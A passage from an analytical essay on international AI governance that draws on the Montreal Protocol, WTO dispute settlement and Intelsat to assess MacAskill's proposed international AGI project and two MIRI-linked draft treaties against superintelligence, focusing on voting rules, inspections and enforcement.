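If trade with each partner is worth only 1 point, a country gains by joining only when all four others have joined. The coalition must be larger when outsiders have less to lose. Retaliatory tariffs by outsiders, which the table includes, also raise the tipping point.

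Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students in Germany, who played for small sums of money in groups of five. In one version, a single player could impose the link between trade and the environment on the whole group. In another, the link needed as many votes as the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to cooperate. When trade was worth 3 points, 19 of 20 groups tried the link under each rule. Four of the 19 then failed to cooperate when one player could impose it, but almost none did when it needed a majority. When trade was worth 1 point, every group tried the link under the first rule but fewer than half succeeded, while under the second rule three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded.

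The players in these experiments were students playing for cents, but there is also evidence from governments. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled when governments ratified treaties. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an earlier version as showing that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused others, because of the trade ban. Every UN member had joined by 2009. Barrett maintains that the threat of the ban was enough and that members never had to impose it.

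The example assumes that all countries are the same size, which is its weakest assumption for an AI treaty. If the United States and China both stayed out, each would still have its own huge market and probably access to the other's. A coalition of everyone else might never be large enough to make either join.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

The trade ban works against states outside the treaty, but the protocol has much weaker tools against a member that cheats. Members settled the compliance procedure after most of the limits were in place, and governments that feared strong enforcement would accept only a soft one. The procedure mainly helps violators comply, and members reserve punishment for extreme cases, according to Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*. Russia openly broke its limits in the 1990s and changed course only in response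 to large payments and threats to its trade.

A more secret violation came to light in 2018. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, should have ended worldwide in 2010, and its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. Scientists measuring the air at remote stations around the world reported that the fall had slowed since 2013, which meant somebody was probably making the gas again.

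The search narrowed when stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, downwind of eastern China, recorded rising concentrations. The scientists used weather data to simulate how the gas travels, then worked backwards from the measurements to the likely source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to that region. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to the scientists' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap.

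China inspected factories and announced prosecutions. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to 52,000 in 2019, Science News reported, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The treaty's members imposed no penalty. The Chinese government had no evident interest in protecting small foam companies, so publicity and diplomatic pressure were enough. They might not be enough if the violator were a government laboratory or a company the government considered essential to its security.

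The detection is encouraging because it required no inspectors on Chinese territory and no Chinese consent. But it took about five years to notice the emissions and another year to locate them, and the monitoring covered only the area upwind of two stations. The source of much of the increase is still unknown. CFC-11 also stays in the air for decades and mixes around the world, while an AI training run leaves nothing comparable for a foreign station to measure.

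### Leaving an old agreement to force acceptance of a new one

The Montreal Protocol included the threat of a new trade ban against countries that stayed outside it. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Community pressed other governments by cancelling an earlier trade commitment.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had guaranteed its members low tariffs in one another's markets since 1948. Between 1986 and 1994, its members negotiated a much larger package that also covered services, patents and copyright. Many developing countries disliked the patent rules. In earlier rounds, members had been able to decline new agreements and keep their existing rights. Because the GATT worked by consensus, the objectors could also have blocked an amendment.

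The Americans and Europeans bypassed them in 1994. They put the whole package into a treaty that created the WTO and that governments had to accept in full or not at all. They then joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which required only 60 days' notice. A country that stayed behind would have kept its GATT rights against the other remaining members but lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. Almost all the old members joined the WTO within a few years.

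The Americans and Europeans kept to the consensus rule but changed what would happen if countries disagreed, so that a country could no longer preserve the old agreement by refusing the new one. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) describes a regular pattern in which governments open trade rounds under the formal rules and close them through bargaining based on power, with results that favour stronger countries.

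The method has limits as a model for AI. It worked because the two largest markets left together. If the United States had left alone, other countries could have kept the old agreement with Europe. The United States and China could jointly use the method on every other country, but it would not work against them.

Goldstein and Sykes argue that the all-or-nothing package, the consensus rule and an overactive appeals court made the WTO too rigid. They say this frustrated both American political parties for two decades and ended in the "informal exit" of the United States. They think the older GATT was more flexible and politically wiser.

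### Rulings that take effect unless everyone objects

Under the GATT, a panel's ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule, which now works as follows:

1. The complaining government asks for talks. If they fail, it requests a panel of experts. The accused can block the first request but not the second.
2. The panel's ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the winner, or one of the two sides appeals.
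3. Appeals went to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, three of whom heard each case. Its ruling also took effect unless every member objected.
4. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
5. If it doesn't comply, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Members must authorise this unless all of them object. Arbitrators can cap the amount at the trade the winner is losing.

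The WTO has the strongest reverse voting rule of the bodies covered here, because the winning government's own vote is always enough to stop the members from rejecting a ruling, whereas the snapback of sanctions on Iran needs a permanent member's veto or a shortage of votes. The WTO has no police or funds to enforce a ruling, so the injured government carries out the penalty itself.

The threat of retaliatory tariffs worked against the United States in 2003. President George W. Bush had imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. Barrett recounts that the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the 2004 election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

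Barrett sees this as a treaty that works, because Europe had an interest in punishing the violation and the United States had an interest in ending it. However, the steel tariffs had by then lasted 21 months, and the WTO allows retaliation only for continuing harm. An AI company that had 21 months to train a forbidden model before its government faced any penalty would probably finish.

### Antigua against the United States

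Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had an online casino industry with many American customers. In 2003 it complained that American laws against remote gambling broke a commitment to open that market. The Appellate Body largely agreed in 2005, because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races while shutting out foreign ones. The United States did not change its law to comply.

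Antigua therefore won the right to retaliate, but tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans and barely affected American exporters. It asked instead to suspend American copyrights and patents, and claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 the arbitrators allowed this but set the amount at $21 million a year. Members formally authorised it in January 2013. Antigua talked of opening a website to sell American films and music without paying the owners, but it is not known to have done so, since this might have invited American pressure on its tourism and aid.

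Antigua won every vote, and the default rule favoured it throughout, but the effect of retaliation depends on the size of the winner's market. An AI treaty that left punishment to the injured state would work for hardly anyone except the United States, China and the European Union. Retaliation by all members, as in the ozone treaty, would solve this, but WTO members have never agreed to it.

### How one member disabled the appeals body

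Any government could block appointments to the Appellate Body because they still needed ordinary consensus, even though no government could block a ruling. The United States began systematically refusing appointments in 2017, as RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports. It accused the Appellate Body of inventing obligations that members had never accepted, including in a case that Brazil won over American cotton subsidies. By December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal.

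A losing government can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that doesn't exist, because a ruling under appeal can't take effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Governments had done so 25 times by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many other governments chose not to appeal and let the ruling stand.

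In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) traces it to a clause in the WTO's rules that lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeals. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The arrangement binds only its members, which include China, the EU, Japan and Britain but not the United States.

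On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Members are also discussing whether to make panel rulings final, which would end appeals.

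At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%. The United States blocked this first request but can't block a second. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases, and Brazil would then have no authority under WTO rules to retaliate.

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism* (2026). Members have brought 55 new cases since the appeals body stopped working. She is right about most members' disputes, but the United States, which has filed more complaints than any other member (124), still chose to disable the appeals body. Automatic penalties are of little use without automatic appointments, as with the Iran sanctions panel. In an AI treaty, judges could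 stay in office until their successors arrive, or an outside official could fill any seat left empty for six months.

### When trade measures work

DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) called the ozone treaty's record "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". Three conditions helped the treaty. First, a few chemical companies, most of them in countries that joined early, made nearly all the CFCs, so the members controlled the supply. Second, those companies could also make the substitutes, and Barrett notes that the treaty opened a market for these as it closed the market for CFCs. Third, customs officers could stop a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator at the border, though the ban on goods made with CFCs failed because inspectors could not tell from the goods that CFCs had been used.

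The threat was credible because members also gained by imposing the ban, which kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett warns that harsher penalties are usually less credible, because they also hurt the states imposing them, and that a ban that outsiders think unfair may start a trade war. Such a ban could also face a challenge at the WTO, though Barrett and Dannenberg read past rulings as more favourable to restrictions that many states adopt together than to those one state adopts alone.

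AI chips meet two of the conditions, since very few companies can make the best ones and members could withhold them from outsiders. AI models don't, because a company can send one abroad as a file or sell access to it over the internet. The missing condition is a substitute. Countries could replace CFCs with other chemicals and still have refrigerators, but a state that gives up training more powerful models has nothing equivalent to buy. Members could offer it access to the AI systems they permit, as the ozone fund offered help with new chemicals, but a government that wants its own models for military reasons would probably refuse.

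## Votes by investment: Intelsat and a proposed AGI project modelled on it

Besides access to permitted AI systems, a treaty could offer states that stop training frontier models a share in a system that the treaty's members build together. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, describes such a project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). It would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He notes that some people set a much lower bar for the term. Governments would vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold a majority. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of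 communications satellites.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network without foreign partners. The telephone company AT&T was prepared to build one on its own, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, gives three reasons why the government chose an international system: it wanted a quick victory in the space race, it wanted to win over developing countries before communism did, and it wanted to prevent an AT&T monopoly, which would probably have served mainly the busy routes between rich countries. Other governments had some leverage, because a network needed their agreement on radio frequencies and their permission for ground stations on their territory.

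Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to develop the system with other countries. In early 1964 American officials judged that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly on launchers and satellite technology, as papers in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show. They expected the Europeans to let Comsat run the system at first only in return for assurances about the system's permanent structure. Comsat wanted to negotiate with each country separately, but the European governments insisted on negotiating together.

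The United States had also invited the Soviet Union to talks several times. When the Soviets accepted in February 1964, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June. By then, he wrote, the deal with the Europeans should be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". At the talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegates questioned why telephone traffic should give the Americans majority control.

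### The terms of 1964

Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the first set of rules. They needed only two governments to take effect and did so on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature. Each member paid a percentage of the cost, which the agreement estimated at $200 million, and had the same percentage of the votes. The percentages reflected expected use, based on international telephone traffic. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists them:

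| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Twelve smaller European members, together | 9.9 |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, a decision needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. Britain and France together could supply the extra votes, but France and West Germany fell just short, with a combined 12.2. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States always needed some European support on these matters.

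If members could not agree within 60 days on the type of satellite for the global system, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. All the European members together could therefore delay such a decision for 60 days but not stop it. The United States had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

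Members that joined later could together hold at most 17% of the votes. Earlier members' shares shrank in proportion, so new members could not push the American share below about 50.6%. A member that failed to pay for three months lost its rights, and after another three months the others could treat it as having left. A member could also leave on three months' notice, but it still had to pay towards contracts signed before then.

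The Europeans accepted American control because it was temporary. The agreement committed its members to seek permanent terms that could take effect by January 1970. But it would remain in force until those terms replaced it, so the United States would keep control if they were delayed. The permanent terms took effect three years late, in February 1973.

### The 40% cap

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), needed ratification by two-thirds of the existing members, holding two-thirds of the votes. The United States could have blocked it but instead accepted a large loss of power. Each member's investment share now depended on its actual use of the satellites, and its votes depended on its investment share. IMF members, by contrast, have to negotiate each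 change in shares. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally.

The board, which was meant to have about 20 governors plus up to five for regional groups of small members, tried to decide unanimously. If it failed, it could pass a measure of substance in two ways:

- At least four governors voted in favour, with two-thirds of the votes between them.
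- All but three governors voted in favour, however few votes they had.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a measure under the first rule, since everyone else had only 60%. Under the second rule, it needed three other governors to withhold their support as well. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. An AI treaty could use the same pair of rules to give its largest member a veto that the other members could override only if nearly all of them agreed.

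Forethought's history of Intelsat suggests why Washington was willing to accept less influence later in exchange for early control. The most important decision, which type of satellite to use, came early. The US government wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator and could serve developing countries through cheaper ground stations, and it got them. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* offered members free use of Soviet satellite channels until the end of 1973, but the organization remained small.

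### How Intelsat became a company

Intelsat's members did more than the Soviet Union to end its near-monopoly. Under the permanent agreement, a member could set up a separate satellite system after consulting the others, whose findings were only recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing international systems were in the American national interest, and private companies entered the market. They complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Telecommunications* that Intelsat's own managers thought decisions among governments took too long. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred almost all its assets to a private company and gave its investors shares in proportion to their investment. The satellite operator SES has since bought the company (SES, 2025).

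A small treaty body, ITSO, which now has 149 member states, remained to check that the company kept serving poor and remote countries. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) describes how badly this has worked. ITSO depends on the company for its budget, which the two are supposed to negotiate in good faith, but the company paid much less than the member states had approved. ITSO began a formal dispute in late 2019, but the company's bankruptcy prevented a final ruling, and some member states had to lend ITSO money, which it still owes them.

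MacAskill's project could face the same problem, because his draft would let members hand the project's technology to a private company by a two-thirds vote. Whoever oversaw that company would need a budget that the company did not control.

### The proposal for AGI

MacAskill calls his note "work-in-progress", does not currently plan to continue the research, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively thinks an international project is feasible and desirable. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips.

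| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Not clearly stated |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Governments only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill accepts that the extra money would speed up AI development. He thinks this is worthwhile because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down or pause at the most dangerous stage.

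Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would share costs and gain foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. He also suggests that the other democracies form a coalition first, as the Europeans did in 1964, and then negotiate with the United States. They could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, to sell those machines to China, or to close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. President Trump opposes integration while the United States leads, so probably only a president who doubted that lead or feared the technology would accept the offer.

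### What 52% of the votes can do

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. The other members would hold at most 48% of the vote, so even together they could not change the outcome, and each would have a voting power index of zero. The proposal does not list budgets among the major decisions, although under Intelsat's 1964 terms the United States needed allies to approve them.

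Major decisions include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and amending or enforcing the treaty. Each needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need five others to agree, and any four others could block it.

The number of extra votes it needs depends on who buys the 23% for sale, because companies can own equity but cannot vote. Suppose that only voting shares count towards the total, and that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing does carry votes:

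| Who buys the 23% | Points of equity that vote | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |

In the first case, the other eight founders have 15 points, barely enough to bring the United States to two-thirds. If any of them with more than a third of a point refused, the United States would have to find votes elsewhere. In the last case, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself, as it would at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. If the reserved 10% carried no votes, the United States would reach two-thirds as soon as companies held 12 of the 23 points.

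The requirement for six founders to agree would then be the only check on major decisions, and the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves it out. Under that draft, the United States could end up amending the treaty alone. It could also remove the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, which MacAskill lists among the constraints that need a two-thirds vote. The omission is probably an oversight, since he wants "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions. Drafters could restore the founders' vote, cap US votes as Intelsat did in 1973, or count unsold and company-held shares in the total, which would always leave the United States 14.7 points short of two-thirds.

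China could buy in as a later investor. If it bought all 23%, it would still need allies with about ten more percentage points to block a major decision, and it would have no say in the founders' vote.

### Kill switches, divided keys and a trade ban

Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The switches are meant to deter the United States from seizing the data centres once they have produced AGI. But if one founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand, with perhaps 2% of the votes, could stop the whole project. MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the switches.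 He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

The second safeguard is to encrypt and divide the model's weights so that unlocking them takes at least six of the nine founders. One method he names is Shamir's secret sharing. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The founders would set the key as the height of such a curve at zero and give each government one other point on it. Any six governments could reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five could learn nothing about it. This would protect stored weights, but once six governments had unlocked a model to run it, whoever controlled the data centre might be able to copy it unless the hardware prevented this.

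Trade is the main pressure on countries outside the project. The draft limits training compute to 10^27 calculations, though the project could change this limit. A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to exceed the limit without permission and had not attacked members, including by hacking. It would receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut any country not in good standing out of all AI-related trade. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, but also offers countries a share of the benefits. It would have the same weakness against China, which has a large home market.

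### Objections and replies

**China would not be a founding member.** MacAskill excludes it because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. He would invite China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier, although Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. He concedes that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China, and that leaving it out could lead to a race or a conflict. He still prefers the smaller project because it is more feasible and makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. Intelsat's experience is only partly reassuring. Beijing joined in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's government left, but satellites did not threaten to give one side a decisive military advantage. The Soviet Union also had little need for an international network, since most of its long-distance traffic was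 domestic, while China has strong reasons to want its own AGI.

**The United States could take over the project.** MacAskill regards American dominance as the most likely alternative to the project, and thinks a coalition would restrain Washington more than having no partners. He also argues that democratic partners would insist on checks and balances because each would fear losing power to the others. But the partners could stop an outright seizure only through the switches and the divided weights, and Washington might reject the switches and find a way around the division of the weights.

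MacAskill accepts that involving more governments could make security harder. He proposes keeping the founding group small, protecting the model weights heavily, and giving outsiders enough benefits that they have less reason to steal. Intelsat shared its inventions and technical data freely with members, which an AGI project could not safely do. Forethought's history of Intelsat suggests reserving full technical access for the founders.

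Nine countries would decide for everyone. MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding alone. The reserved equity would give other countries some of the profits, but at most about 13% of the votes, even if companies bought all the equity for sale.

He also has doubts about slow decisions and about concentrating so much power in one project, when private companies under good regulation might do better. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress less than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

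Like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, the draft is interim. Its members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 the American lead was expected to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate credible. AGI could widen the lead, and Forethought acknowledges in its history that the United States might be less willing to give up control if its power were growing. If the interim terms continued until members agreed on new ones, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52% indefinitely. To prevent this, the drafters could make the American majority lapse on the deadline unless two-thirds of the other founders voted to extend it.

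## Two draft treaties against superintelligence with opposite voting rules

MacAskill's project would let a group of governments build AGI together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI thinks building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, according to its *Summary* (2026).

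People linked to MIRI published two draft treaties in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed in November. It keeps most of the September draft's prohibitions but gives most decisions to the United States and China instead of a majority of a 15-member council.

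### What both drafts prohibit

Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Smaller runs need approval only if they exceed 10^22. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 and about two years to reach 10^24. Any larger group of chips must go into a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals. Members must also stop research that would make AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.

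MIRI's limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train its V3 model, three times MIRI's limit, and MacAskill's draft would allow a thousand times as many calculations as MIRI's. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. Many of those proposals require models above the threshold to pass audits, or allow only an international laboratory to develop them.

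The drafts concentrate on training, but Scher and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. If an AI system that can do much of the work of AI research already exists, governments would also have to control its use. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing systems could do that much of the research, though they noted that some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code.

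Neither draft sets a threshold for entry into force, so under the Vienna Convention any government at the talks could delay the treaty by not ratifying it. Real negotiators would almost certainly require ratification by the United States and China instead.

### A council of fifteen and a council of two

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by region | The United States and China, which may admit others |
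| Most council decisions | Majority, with one vote each | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Each council member, over any decision of the technical body |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 | Go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Amendments | Any one member can stop them | Bind every member once the council agrees |
| Who pays | All members, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |
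| Role of members outside the council | One vote each in a yearly conference that elects ten council members and adopts the budget | Recommendations, and a review conference every three years |

Under *Article III* of the September draft, the five permanent members always have a seat, but their votes count the same as anyone else's. The nuclear powers are in much the same position on the IAEA's Board. Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to an American data centre or require China to give up AI chips, and the ten elected members could provide those votes without any of the five.

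A majority could also change the limit on training. In an emergency, the head of the agency can change it immediately for 30 days. After that, a majority of the council members present and voting can keep the change. The council can meet with only ten members, so six votes might be enough.

Amendments are much harder to pass. Under *Article XIV*, every member must accept an amendment. If the council recommends one, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so one small state can still stop it. Six governments could change the training limit, but a great power that objected would need every member's consent to change the voting rules, and its only other choice would be to leave the treaty.

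In the November draft, a proposal lapses if the United States and China disagree. Emergency changes to the training limit also lapse after 30 days unless both approve them. These rules could weaken the treaty over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the ban on research, in two years a training run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 now. Governments would have to lower the limit to compensate, and either country could block the change.

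### Why the authors put two powers in charge

The authors' main reason is that the United States and China do most frontier AI development, so no agreement would work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but did nothing about the rest, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two powers together to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state.

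They also argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, which matters because the technology is moving so fast, and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They deliberately leave open who else might join the council. Other powerful states, or those with leverage over the chip supply, could bargain for a seat. But each new member would gain a veto, so Washington and Beijing would have a strong reason not to admit anyone.

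Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board, which oversees nuclear inspections. No member of that Board has a veto, so it is a much better precedent for the September draft. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer to what Scher and colleagues propose. The lead author makes this comparison in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that each side would want to check for itself that the other had shut down a data centre, as Washington and Moscow checked each other's missiles under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

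### What happens when the two disagree

If American satellites photographed what looked like a secret data centre in western China, the United States could request a challenge inspection under the November draft. The council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block it. The United States could likewise block an inspection of its own sites. Under the September draft, China could block the inspection only if seven other council members also withheld their votes.

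The draft's inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote to stop it. The draft reverses this default, so an inspection goes ahead only if members vote for it. The convention also bars the accuser and the accused from voting, but the draft could not copy that rule because in a dispute between the two powers nobody would be left to vote.

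It would be better to give each power a fixed number of inspections a year that need no approval. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so negotiators could make inspections up to that limit a right.

The veto matters less at declared sites, where inspectors would always be present. Each power would also keep its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share all its findings with both powers. Refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. These points are a fair defence of the rule for very large sites, which are hard to hide. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find clusters of 1,000, so inspections would be most useful for the smaller sites.

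For the larger permitted training runs, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a refusal by either stops it. This rule suits the treaty's purpose because losing a useful model is less serious than risking a dangerous one. But it also lets either country hold back a competitor. If an American inspector refused a French company's run, France could complain only to a council in which the United States has a veto.

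The September draft favours the developer instead. If the agency has not replied within 30 days, the run may start, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A member can appeal against excessive delay.

### From a complaint to an air strike

Both drafts set out nearly the same path from suspicion to force. In the November version it works as follows:

1. A member that suspects another tells it so, and also informs the council and the head of the technical body. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
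2. If that does not settle the matter, the council can request documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection. The accused must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
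4. A member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may take Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
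5. The acting state publishes its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.
6. The council reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can impose the measures in step 3 on the state responsible.

The United States and China can each use a veto to protect themselves or an ally at steps 2, 3 and 6. Step 4 needs nobody's approval, since the council may recommend force but a member does not have to wait for its recommendation. Either power can therefore block an inspection but not an air strike. A government that fails to get an inspection would have only more hostile options left. It could also veto any later finding against its own strike. In the September draft, a majority of the council could make that finding and would report to all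 members.

Negotiators could reduce the danger by reversing the two rules, so that inspections go ahead without a vote and military force requires both powers to agree.

### Whether preventive force would be legal

Both drafts justify Protective Actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and so quickly that states may have to act first.

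The Charter's text does not easily support this argument. Article 51 protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but the drafts extend this to a system that does not yet exist and that its developer may not intend as a weapon. Governments rejected a similar argument in June 1981, after Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence against a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

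A treaty could not easily solve the problem, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other agreements. Members might consent to military action on their own territory by ratifying, but it is doubtful that this consent would remain valid if a government withdrew it just before an attack. States outside the treaty would not have consented, and at most the members could promise not to object to an attack on one of them.

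Scher and colleagues reply that states act to protect themselves regardless of the law, and no agreement can prevent it. They cite the Stuxnet computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They argue that writing the rules down strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to limit abuse. These examples show that states use force in this way, but not that the force was legal. Their argument is stronger as an ethical one. If a secret project were likely to kill everyone, many people would support a strike even if it were illegal. The dispute would then be about the evidence, which might be incomplete if inspectors had been blocked.

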